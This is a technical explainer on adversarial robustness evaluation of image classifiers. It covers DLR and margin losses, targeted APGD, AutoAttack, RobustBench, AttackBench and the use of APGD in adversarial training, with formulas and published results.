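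Croce and Hein object that the margin loss still changes with the scale of the logits, which an extreme rescaling could in principle exploit to mask gradients. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes this dependence. Let π₁, π₂, … be the classes in decreasing order of their logits:

DLR = −(g_c − max gᵢ) / (g_π₁ − g_π₃), with the maximum over i ≠ c

To prove the invariance, we replace every logit gᵢ with s·gᵢ + t, where s > 0. The order of the classes doesn't change. The numerator and denominator are each a difference of two logits, so t cancels in both and both are multiplied by s. The factor s then cancels in the ratio, leaving the loss unchanged. For example, the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) give a loss of −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying them by 100 gives −200/400 = −0.5.

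The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only for a misclassified one. Its denominator also steers the search towards points where the second-largest logit is close to the largest and the third-largest is well below both, which Croce and Hein describe as a bias towards changing the decision.

The targeted version aims at a chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −(g_c − g_t) / (g_π₁ − (g_π₃ + g_π₄)/2)

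Targeted DLR needs a different denominator because, if the correct class ranked first and the target third, the original denominator would equal the numerator and the loss would stay at −1 with zero gradient. Using the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in place of the third-largest avoids this. DLR therefore needs at least three classes and targeted DLR at least four, while cross-entropy and the margin loss also work with two.

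Croce and Hein compared the margin and DLR losses on the 43 ℓ∞ models they used to compare APGD with PGD. With the best attack for each loss, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on individual models and at most 5 points better. On models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

Scale invariance alone cannot account for the 21-point difference. Rescaling the logits changes neither the signs of the margin loss's gradient nor the ranking of points by loss, so in exact arithmetic APGD follows the same path at any scale. The difference must come mostly from DLR's denominator, which changes the gradient's direction. This change doesn't always strengthen the attack. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, whose badly scaled logits illustrate the case for DLR, the best fixed-step attack left 40.21% accuracy with the margin loss and 44.45% with untargeted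 DLR.

Later results also suggest that DLR's advantage is that it avoids severe failures. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran plain PGD with each loss on 25 models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. The margin loss beat DLR on all 25, but by at most 1.5 points. Cross-entropy beat both on a few models but trailed the margin loss by more than six points on another, so the researchers conclude that nobody can pick the best loss for a model in advance.

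### Nine targets against random restarts

An untargeted attack on the margin or DLR loss tends to push the image towards whichever wrong class has the highest logit, but this may not be the easiest class to reach. For example, suppose the logits at the original image are (5, 4, 3, 0), with the first class correct, and an attacker can move in two directions by amounts a and b, with a total length of at most 0.6. The second logit is 4 + a and the third is 3 + 4b; the other two stay fixed. Only the third logit can exceed the correct class's 5, since it can reach 5.4 while the second can reach only 4.6.

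Starting from the original image, the margin loss includes only one rival class, the second. Maximising it drives a up to 0.6, where it stays, and the attack fails. Untargeted DLR also fails, because lowering the third logit enlarges the loss's denominator, so the attack makes b negative and moves away from the third class, the only one it could reach. Cross-entropy depends on both rival classes. The third logit responds four times as strongly as the second, which more than makes up for the third class's lower probability, and APGD finds the adversarial example on its second step. An attack that targets the third class also finds it.

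Random restarts would help in this small example, since some starting points already favour the third class, but they help less on real images. Antoniou and colleagues cite earlier work by Tashiro and colleagues suggesting that random starting points produce nearly identical outputs, so repeated runs end in similar results. Targeted runs differ because each one aims at a different wrong class, and nine runs cover all nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10.

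Croce and Hein compared untargeted APGD on DLR with the targeted version. The untargeted attack had five random restarts, and the targeted attack ran once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack was stronger in 35 of 36 cases. It lowered robust accuracy from 46.03% to 44.28% for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and from 48.41% to 35.93% for a network by Kim and Wang. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack used nine runs and the untargeted attack used five. On MNIST, the untargeted attack did better on six of nine models.

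The targeted attack in Torchattacks sets the number of targets to the number of classes minus one. This gives nine targets for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100, where Croce and Hein used nine.

### Why cross-entropy did best on randomised defences

Some defences add randomness to the classifier, so the same image can receive different predictions on different runs. An image just across the decision boundary may then be classified correctly on the next run. Maximising cross-entropy keeps reducing the classifier's confidence in the correct class after the prediction has changed, which Croce and Hein say is why it helps against randomised models.

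They tested it in nine settings, using untargeted losses and normally averaging 20 gradients at each point to reduce noise. Cross-entropy lowered accuracy more than DLR in all nine, by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points. For example, it reduced the accuracy of a defence by Yang and colleagues (2019) to 21.5%, compared with 24.3% for DLR. The nine results are not fully independent, because six come from one family of models, for which Croce and Hein made the adversarial images on one version and reused them on the other two.

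### Mixing losses within one run

Because different losses fail on different models, some researchers use several in the same attack. Antoniou and colleagues divide 100 PGD iterations into two or three equal stages and change the loss between stages. Each stage continues from where the previous one ended. Their main test used a fixed step of ε/4, no momentum and no random start.

Maximising cross-entropy first and then the margin loss lowered robust accuracy more than either loss alone on all 25 models. Compared with the better single loss for each model, the average further drop was 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, about 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Combining the margin and DLR losses barely helped, presumably because they are similar. The order of the losses also mattered. On a network by Engstrom and colleagues, robust accuracy was 50.29% when the attack started with cross-entropy and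 50.95% when it started with the margin loss.

On the same network, adding the two losses together in fixed proportions reduced robust accuracy to 51.59% at best. Two separate runs of 50 steps reduced it to 50.75%, counting the attack as successful if either run succeeded. Antoniou and colleagues think the second stage benefits from the progress made in the first. They also observed that the distance between successive iterates jumps when the loss changes, which suggests a wider search.

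This plain attack with three stages (cross-entropy, margin, DLR) was stronger than untargeted APGD with either cross-entropy or DLR on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. It reduced the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' network to 50.27%, compared with 51.72% and 52.67% for the two versions of APGD. An attack with a fixed step size and a better sequence of losses can therefore beat one with an adaptive step size and a single loss. Antoniou and colleagues did not include targeted APGD, which needs several times the computation.

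Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), apply the idea to APGD itself. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy in the initialisation and DLR in the main loop, and Variant B swaps the two losses. As they describe it, initialisation consists of one gradient computation before the loop, so in Variant A cross-entropy should determine only the first step. But that step has length 2ε and can move every pixel to the edge of its range.

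Variant A+ adds a few steps before the DLR stage. At each of these steps, it finds each image's tenth-ranked class and moves the image away from that class using the negated targeted DLR loss. It switches to ordinary DLR at the first large jump in the share of images whose tenth-ranked class is unchanged from the previous step. Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not tune the choice of the tenth class.

These are the robust accuracies for one network architecture under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255, 100 steps and a single start:

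| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Variant B | Variant A | Variant A+ | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 69.55% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 43.01% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 68.27% | 66.21% | 67.51% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 36.45% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

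On CIFAR-10, Variant A+ took 275 seconds and the targeted attack took 1,938, about seven times as long. Across the twelve models Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested, A+ came within 0.01 to 0.70 points of the targeted attack. On the four models where they used five restarts, the targeted attack took less than twice as long as A+. They suggest replacing untargeted APGD with Variant A or A+ in evaluations, but adding either one to the targeted attack hardly changed the result. The hybrid is therefore most useful where nine targeted runs would take too long.

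*MOS-Attack* (2025) optimises several losses at once rather than in sequence, using a set of adversarial examples for each image. With eight losses, it outperformed eight separate attacks that used one loss each.

### Which loss suits training

An evaluator only needs to find a permitted image that is misclassified, so any loss that finds one will do. But in adversarial training the outer step lowers a particular loss, normally cross-entropy, and the min-max objective requires the inner attack to maximise that same loss. The argument from Danskin's theorem also depends on this match. An image that maximises DLR may be misclassified and still have a lower cross-entropy than another image in the ball, in which case it gives a looser lower bound on the inner maximum. Cross-entropy is therefore the natural choice for the inner attack. It also needs only one run per image, whereas targeted DLR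 would multiply the computation in every training step by the number of targets. Torchattacks uses cross-entropy by default.

This argument rests on the form of the objective. Neither Croce and Hein nor Antoniou and colleagues trained networks with different attack losses to compare the results. A counterargument is that the image that maximises cross-entropy may be one the classifier gets right. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes BETA, a margin-based inner maximisation that succeeds in the paper's three-class example, where cross-entropy fails.

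Even an exact solution to the min-max problem does not guarantee high robust accuracy. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that under cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR, a classifier that is wrong on almost every attacked image can have a lower worst-case loss than one that is right on all of them. In a two-class example with 100 images, suppose the first classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.5001 on every attacked image. Its robust accuracy is 100% and its average cross-entropy is 0.6929. The second gives the correct class 0.4999 on 99 images and almost 1 on the last, so its robust accuracy is 1%, yet its average loss is lower, at 0.6864. The example is extreme, but Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy under their attacks had the higher classification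 error. A low adversarial cross-entropy at the end of training is therefore no substitute for measuring robust accuracy, preferably with a loss that the training attack did not use.

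## How APGD compares with other attacks on fixed models

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on the same trained networks, using the same loss and number of iterations. In one experiment, they tracked the loss over long runs on four networks, and in the other, they measured final robust accuracy on 43 networks.

### Loss and accuracy over the course of a run

The first experiment used two robust networks for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. For each dataset, one network came from Mądry and colleagues and the other from Zhang and colleagues (2019), who trained theirs with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. On 1,000 test images, Croce and Hein ran PGD with the same momentum as APGD for 1,000 iterations at each of seven constant step sizes: 2ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/100. They ran APGD separately with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations because its checkpoints depend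 on the budget.

At every budget, APGD reached a higher average cross-entropy than PGD did with any of the seven step sizes. It also almost always produced the lowest robust accuracy. PGD soon levelled off, while APGD kept improving with larger budgets. When Croce and Hein repeated the experiment without momentum in PGD, PGD reached a much lower loss on MNIST, but little else changed.

APGD therefore makes better use of extra iterations, at least on these four networks. None of them has severe gradient masking, and the smallest budget was 25 iterations, more than adversarial training usually uses.

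### Forty-three networks and six versions of PGD

The second experiment covered all 43 deterministic networks in Croce and Hein's study that had been trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They ran PGD with three constant step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five random restarts. They compared APGD with the best of the six PGD versions on each network. This is a demanding test for APGD, because PGD's settings were picked after the results were known.

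They also compared APGD's average robust accuracy with that of the PGD version that most often came first. For all three losses, this was PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | Networks where APGD matched or beat the best of six | Average after PGD (momentum, ε/4) | Average after APGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% | 0.84 |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% | 0.96 |
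| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% | 1.94 |

The count of 32 for cross-entropy includes two ties, both on networks by Atzmon and colleagues. On the six networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, APGD came first on four with cross-entropy, five with the margin loss and four with DLR.

The average gain of one to two points is larger than the gain on a typical network because a few networks with very large differences raise the average. With DLR, for example, three of the 43 networks account for nearly half of the total gain, with differences of 12 to 13 points each. With cross-entropy, the median difference between APGD and PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 is 0.25 points, or 25 images in a test set of 10,000. The difference on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is also 0.25 points.

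Someone who already knows a good step size for a network therefore gains little from APGD. The main benefit is that nobody has to find one. The best step varies widely between networks, as these results for PGD without momentum on cross-entropy show:

| CIFAR-10 network | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Shafahi and colleagues (2019) | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
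| Pang and colleagues (2019), first network | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% | 3.53% |
| Mustafa and colleagues (2019) | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Zhang and Xu (2020) | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |

Choosing a step size of 2ε because it worked on Mustafa and colleagues' network would have overstated the robustness of Pang and colleagues' network by almost 14 points. Using ε/10 on Mustafa and colleagues' network would have overstated its robustness by nearly as much. With the same settings throughout, APGD came within a tenth of a point of the best result, or beat it, on the first four networks, but it was almost seven points worse on the fifth.

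### The networks where APGD lost

With cross-entropy, at least one version of PGD beat APGD on 11 networks. The margin was less than 0.1 points on five of them and 2.2 to 6.8 points on the other six, where PGD did best with the largest step, 2ε. Across all the losses, Croce and Hein found that PGD beat APGD by more than a point only where the 2ε step outperformed the other step sizes.

A constant step of 2ε is usually a poor choice. Croce and Hein think the defences where it works best have distorted the loss surface, so that climbing it gradually doesn't work. Without momentum, PGD with this step jumps between corners of the permitted box, which they liken to an "informed random search". When the gradient is unreliable, trying many distant points can work better than refining one.

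Despite these wins, PGD still estimated robustness poorly. On five of the six networks, all for CIFAR-10, the best PGD result with cross-entropy left accuracy 17 to 34 points higher than a combination of different attacks did. Changing the loss helped more than changing the step size. On Zhang and Xu's network, replacing cross-entropy with DLR reduced the accuracy after APGD from 69.36% to 49.40%. APGD still did worse than the best PGD version, but the gap shrank from 6.8 points to 2.7.

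### What momentum and the step-size rule contribute

APGD adds three things to PGD: momentum, a rule for halving the step, and a return to the best point after each halving. Croce and Hein did not remove these one at a time. Their comparison of APGD with momentum PGD at a constant step of 2ε still partly separates the effects, because this version of PGD is essentially APGD without the halving and the returns.

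| Attack on cross-entropy | Average robust accuracy over the 43 networks |
|---|---|
| PGD, constant 2ε | 55.12% |
| PGD, constant 2ε, with momentum | 54.70% |
| APGD (2ε at first, momentum, halving, return to best point) | 54.00% |

On average, momentum lowers robust accuracy by 0.4 points, and the combination of halving the step size and returning to the best point found so far lowers it by another 0.7. With a constant step of ε/4, momentum lowers it by only 0.2 points, mostly because of the MNIST networks. This is consistent with momentum's purpose in APGD, which was to steady the very large early steps.

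Momentum strengthened the attack on some networks and weakened it on others, which the averages don't show. On Shafahi and colleagues' network, momentum reduced accuracy from 48.83% to 47.07%, and halving with returns reduced it further to 43.30%. On the five CIFAR-10 networks where APGD lost badly, momentum weakened the attack and accounts for most of the deficit, probably because it stops the attack from jumping freely between corners. On Zhang and Xu's network, for example, momentum raised accuracy from 62.52% to 68.88%, and the other two components raised it only to 69.36%.

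APGD was weaker than PGD, however, on the sixth network, an MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues. It left an accuracy of 23.83%, whereas all six versions of PGD left between 20.2% and 20.6%. Halving the step size and returning to the best point found so far seem to have weakened the attack here.

The study does not separate the effect of halving the step size from the effect of returning to the best point found so far. An attack that halved its step size but continued from its current point might do as well as APGD or clearly worse. Testing this would only require removing one operation from the algorithm.

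### AutoAttack

Since no single attack worked on every network, Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two existing methods. They called the ensemble AutoAttack and fixed all its settings:

1. APGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations.
2. APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with one run of 100 iterations for each of nine target classes.
3. The targeted version of FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also with nine targets and 100 iterations each. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, rather than the highest loss within a given ball. It treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat near the current point and moves towards it.
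4. Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries. It changes the image at random and reads only the classifier's scores.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Using different kinds of attack helps because each one fails badly on some network where another succeeds, and because attacks that reduce a network's accuracy to similar levels often succeed on different images.

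The first test covered 49 deterministic networks from published defences, 43 trained for ℓ∞ and six for ℓ2. On 48 of them, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The reduction was more than 10 points on 13 networks and more than 30 on eight. The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, whose robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% under the originally reported attack, a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. AutoAttack also found lower accuracy than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven.

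The next table gives five examples:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Wang and Zhang (2019), first network | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Chan and colleagues (2020) | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
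| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

Of the four attacks, targeted APGD contributes most to the combined result. Used alone, it beat the reported figure on 45 of the 49 networks, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD on cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while each of the others trailed by at least 59 points on some network. On 32 of the 49 networks, adding the other three attacks lowered its result by 0.3 points or less.

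The additional attacks are useful mainly on MNIST and against defences that mask gradients. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of nine networks. One such defence, Xiao and colleagues' classifier, is a discontinuous function of its input. Square Attack did much better against it than either version of APGD, while FAB failed on every image the classifier had got right.

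The test also changed the ranking of defences. Several defences whose papers claimed record robustness were clearly less robust than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. The strongest defences were variations on adversarial training, and many used extra training data.

### RobustBench and its restrictions

A standard attack makes it possible to compare defences from different papers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) presented a public leaderboard that used AutoAttack for this purpose. It contained more than 120 evaluations, and more than 80 of the networks were available for download. The leaderboard ran AutoAttack's four attacks in sequence, applying each one only to the images that had withstood the earlier ones, which saves computation without changing the result.

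RobustBench accepted only classifiers that had gradients that were not generally zero, gave the same output each time for the same image, and contained no optimisation loop in their prediction step. Croce and colleagues argue that defences without these properties usually make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust, and that no standard attack evaluates such defences reliably. The high reliability they report for AutoAttack therefore applies to networks that meet these conditions.

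AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an eligible network. The black-box Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' network by more than 10 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved, a known symptom of masked gradients. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. At the time, this network was the only leaderboard entry that triggered the warning.

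The leaderboard also shows the risk of testing new attacks on too few networks. Researchers often test them on the networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best attack was only 0.03 points ahead of the second best, which was 0.04 points ahead of the third. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may already overfit to these networks and recommend comparing attacks on many models.

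### Attacks designed for a particular defence

AutoAttack uses the same four attacks on every network, whatever its defence. An adaptive attack exploits a weakness of the particular defence. For example, an attacker might remove a layer that hides the gradient, or choose a loss that accounts for a built-in detector. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences in this way. Their designers had all tried their own adaptive attacks, but these were too weak.

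Adaptive attacks normally require an expert to study each defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) automates part of this work. Its program chooses among eight basic attacks, including APGD, FAB and Square Attack, and among several losses, and it sets the attacks' parameters. It can also attack a copy of the network in which it has removed a layer or replaced a layer's unhelpful gradient with that of a smooth approximation. An adversarial example found on the copy counts only if it also fools the original network.

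The program first runs APGD with cross-entropy on the possible copies and keeps the one that is easiest to attack. It then tries many attacks on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter of the attacks, doubles the sample and repeats until one attack is left. It sets aside the images that this attack has broken and looks for another attack to use on the rest.

Yao and colleagues compared their program with AutoAttack on 24 defences. They added the same gradient replacement to AutoAttack so that it could handle layers without useful gradients. Their program found 3.0% to 50.8% additional adversarial examples on ten of the defences. On the other 14, it was about as strong as AutoAttack and typically twice as fast.

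This is evidence against relying on one fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't show that APGD's way of choosing steps is poor, since APGD was among the attacks the program could select. The range of 3.0% to 50.8% also suggests that the shortfall depends heavily on the defence. A good AutoAttack result should therefore be treated as weaker evidence of robustness for a new kind of defence than for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

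Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, say in the original paper that it is not "the ultimate adversarial attack" and recommend it as a minimum test for new defences. A high robust accuracy under AutoAttack therefore means only that a defence has passed this minimum test. Croce and colleagues invite adaptive evaluations from other researchers, and the leaderboard lists the lower robust accuracy when another attack beats AutoAttack.

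### A faster rival based on better starting points

Other researchers have tried to match AutoAttack with less computation. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called A³, which is unrelated to Yao and colleagues' program A3. A³ uses PGD on the margin loss. Within each run, its step size shrinks from ε towards zero along a cosine curve, regardless of the search's progress. Its two new elements are how it chooses starting points and how it divides the budget among images.

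The attack by Liu and colleagues adapts a method by Tashiro and colleagues to choose its starting points. That method draws a random weight for each class and takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, instead of adding random noise to the pixels. The attack then starts from an image whose logits already differ from those of the original. Liu and colleagues recorded which weights led to successful attacks on 11 defences and found that they were not evenly distributed and that the most common signs differed between networks. Their attack therefore uses the first run to estimate which signs work for a given network and draws the weights for later runs accordingly.

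The attack divides its budget by ranking the images by loss before each run and abandoning those with the lowest loss, on which it is unlikely to succeed. The proportion it abandons rises by 10 percentage points per run up to 90%, and then gradually to 97%. The remaining images receive more iterations. The abandoned images count as robust, so the result is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy.

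Liu and colleagues tested the method on 35 defences for CIFAR-10 and 12 for CIFAR-100. It left a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every one, by 0.1 points on average. It also needed 10.4 times fewer forward passes (computing the logits) and 5.4 times fewer backward passes (computing the gradient). The savings were much smaller on some defences that mask gradients, such as Zhang and Wang's feature-scattering network, where the factors were 2.7 and 1.5.

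Liu and colleagues compared A³ with the full AutoAttack ensemble, so these factors don't show how it compares with APGD alone. On Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack used 39.1 million forward and 9.8 million backward passes. Square Attack accounted for about 24.6 million of the forward passes, since 4,921 images survived and each took 5,000 queries. Targeted APGD needs 900 gradient steps for each surviving image, or about 4.4 million in total. A³ needed 1.68 million, which is 5.8 times fewer than the full ensemble and at least 2.6 times fewer than targeted APGD. The robust accuracies were very close, at 49.16% for A³ and 49.32% for targeted APGD in Croce and Hein's test.

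The results on Zhang and Wang's network suggest that starting points can matter more than the step-size rule. With 500 iterations per image, PGD on the margin loss left 52.98% robust accuracy. Learned starting points reduced this to 38.08%, and abandoning difficult images reduced it to 36.72%. In Croce and Hein's experiment, untargeted APGD on DLR left 48.96% with the same 500 iterations, and targeted APGD left 37.29% with 900. Both the learned starting points and the nine targets push the search towards classes that an untargeted attack might never approach, which is probably why their results are similar. However, the two studies used different losses and step schedules, so this comparison is only approximate.

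### An independent benchmark

Most of these comparisons come from people presenting a new attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) instead tested 102 implementations of 20 existing attacks under the same conditions. It allowed each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD iterations. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, including one undefended network for each dataset.

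AttackBench doesn't measure robust accuracy at a single ε. For each image, it looks for the smallest perturbation with which the attack succeeds. APGD works with a fixed ε, so the benchmark runs it repeatedly with different values to find the smallest one that works. These results give a curve of robust accuracy against ε, and a stronger attack has a smaller area under its curve. The score compares this area with that of an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image:

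score = (R − A) / (R − B)

Here A is the area for the attack under test, and B is the area for the imaginary best attack. R is the area of a rectangle whose height is the network's clean accuracy and whose width is the ε at which the best attack has broken every image. If R is 9, B is 3 and A is 3.6, the score is 5.4/6, or 90%. A score of 100% means the attack found the smallest known perturbation for every image.

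The next table gives the best version of each of four attacks under ℓ∞. The basic iterative method, by Kurakin and colleagues, uses a constant step size in its published form. PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) searches directly for a small perturbation.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| APGD, untargeted | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 94.6% | 98.0% |
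| PDPGD | 90.8% | 98.2% |

Targeted APGD ranked first on both datasets. Untargeted APGD was almost as good on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it came slightly behind the much older basic iterative method. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, untargeted APGD tied for first at 92.9% with DDN, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation. Cinà and colleagues consider this impressive for a method not designed to find minimal perturbations.

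They also looked for features that the best attacks share. Nearly all of them ignore the length of the gradient, and no first-place attack uses a fixed step size. Momentum is much less common. This agrees with the case for APGD but is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one component at a time, because the attacks differ in many other ways.

Scores differed far more between implementations of APGD than between the leading attacks. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the version in the ART library scored 77.5%, 20 points below Croce and Hein's original code. Cinà and colleagues found that ART runs five random restarts by default, while the original runs one. The extra runs use up the budget before AttackBench can try smaller values of ε, so the low score partly reflects how the benchmark tests fixed-ε attacks.

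On ImageNet, the original code did badly, scoring 39.1% under ℓ∞ and 36.2% under ℓ2, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97.0% and 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues observe that the original code used cross-entropy and AdvLib uses DLR. That difference seems unlikely to fully explain the gap. In Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ comparison, untargeted APGD left the ImageNet network with 30.9% accuracy using cross-entropy and 32.0% using DLR, so cross-entropy was slightly better.

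In these results, targeted APGD remains among the strongest general-purpose ℓ∞ attacks, but its lead over its rivals is smaller than its lead over PGD was in 2020. No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, which supports combining several, as AutoAttack does. More recent work has mainly tried to reduce the computation APGD needs. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested their faster untargeted variants, still aiming to match the result of targeted APGD.

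## How APGD works inside a training loop

Evaluators run APGD on a trained network and can use hundreds of gradient steps per image. In adversarial training, the weights change after every batch, so the attack has to be rerun for every batch in every epoch, usually with ten steps or fewer. This limit keeps the amount of computation manageable but gives APGD few chances to adjust its step size.

### The loop

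With θ for the network's weights, the loop looks like this:

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        augment x, and y too if the augmentation mixes images
        z ← highest-loss point from APGD(g_θ, x, y, ε, N), with θ fixed
        loss ← average of L(g_θ(z), y) over the batch
        θ ← optimiser step on the gradient of the loss with respect to θ
```

The weight update treats z as an ordinary image and does not differentiate through the attack steps that produced it. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* gives a loop of this form that clears the stored weight gradients between the attack and the update, so that gradients from the attack don't affect the weights. On CIFAR-10, it trains for 100 epochs in batches of 128, using ten APGD steps with ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*,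 use two APGD steps with ε = 4/255 and the cross-entropy loss.

Singh and colleagues also use APGD to choose which saved version of a network to keep. For small networks, they run one-step APGD on 4,000 separate validation images and keep the most robust version. For larger networks, they use ten steps because the one-step scores were too close together.

### What changes from evaluation

During training, APGD uses all N steps on every image, even those the network misclassifies before the attack starts, because the goal is to find the point with the highest loss. In an evaluation, the attack can stop on an image once the classifier gets it wrong. Training normally uses a single run, since every restart would add another N steps. The difference in budget between training and evaluation shows up in the public code for *Adversarial robustness against multiple and single ℓp-threat models* (2022),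 which has one option for the number of attack steps in training and another for a final evaluation with APGD.

Attack libraries are usually designed for evaluation, so their defaults can be unsuitable for training. The default call in Torchattacks attacks only the images that the network classifies correctly, and it returns an altered image only if the attack succeeds. An attack that cut accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%, as seven-step PGD did on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, would return 62.7% of the images unaltered, so the network would train mostly on clean images. The default call also resets PyTorch's random seed, so each batch draws its random start from the same sequence, and later random operations such as dropout may repeat too. The library's `perturb` method with `best_loss=True` avoids both problems and still keeps a separate step size for each image.

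Labels can be more complicated in training. Singh and colleagues use MixUp, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Both methods blend the labels as well. They also use label smoothing, which spreads a tenth of the label's weight evenly over all classes. If qᵢ is the weight that the label gives to class i, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient become

CE = −Σ qᵢ · log pᵢ

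∇CE = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ∇gᵢ

Suppose an image is labelled 70% cat and 30% dog, and the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.5, dog 0.4 and a third class 0.1. The cross-entropy gradient weights the three logit gradients by −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the attack pushes the dog logit up even though dog is partly right. Misclassification has no clear meaning for a mixed label, and the margin and DLR losses would have to change because they need a single correct class. Cross-entropy works unchanged, which is another reason to use it in training. The Torchattacks version of APGD accepts only one class per image, so a trainer who mixes labels has to modify it.

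With label smoothing, the correct class's term in the attack gradient can push the correct logit up. This happens when the classifier gives that class a probability pᵢ above its smoothed target qᵢ of about 0.9, which makes pᵢ − qᵢ positive. A trainer can avoid this by smoothing the labels only in the weight update, but then the attack maximises a slightly different loss from the one that training minimises.

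The implementer must also choose whether batch-normalisation layers run in training or evaluation mode during the attack. In training mode, a layer rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch, while in evaluation mode it uses running averages from earlier batches. If APGD runs in training mode, each forward pass updates those averages with intermediate adversarial images. An image's loss also depends on the rest of the batch, so it can rise because other images have changed, which undermines APGD's separate tests for each image. Evaluation mode avoids both effects, but the attack then targets a slightly different function from the one that the update trains.

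*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) tests easily neglected settings, including the batch-normalisation mode, and finds that poor settings can greatly harm the trained model. Layer normalisation, which Singh and colleagues use in their networks, avoids the batch-normalisation issue because it handles each image separately.

### The cost of N steps

Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. Training with N attack steps therefore takes N + 1 forward-backward passes per image per epoch, compared with one for ordinary training.

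Singh and colleagues compare training runs by multiplying the passes per image in each epoch by the number of epochs. Fifty epochs with two steps take 150 passes per image, the same as 75 epochs with one step or 37.5 with three. The ten-step CIFAR-10 runs in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* take 1,100 passes per image over 100 epochs, or 55 million for the 50,000 training images.

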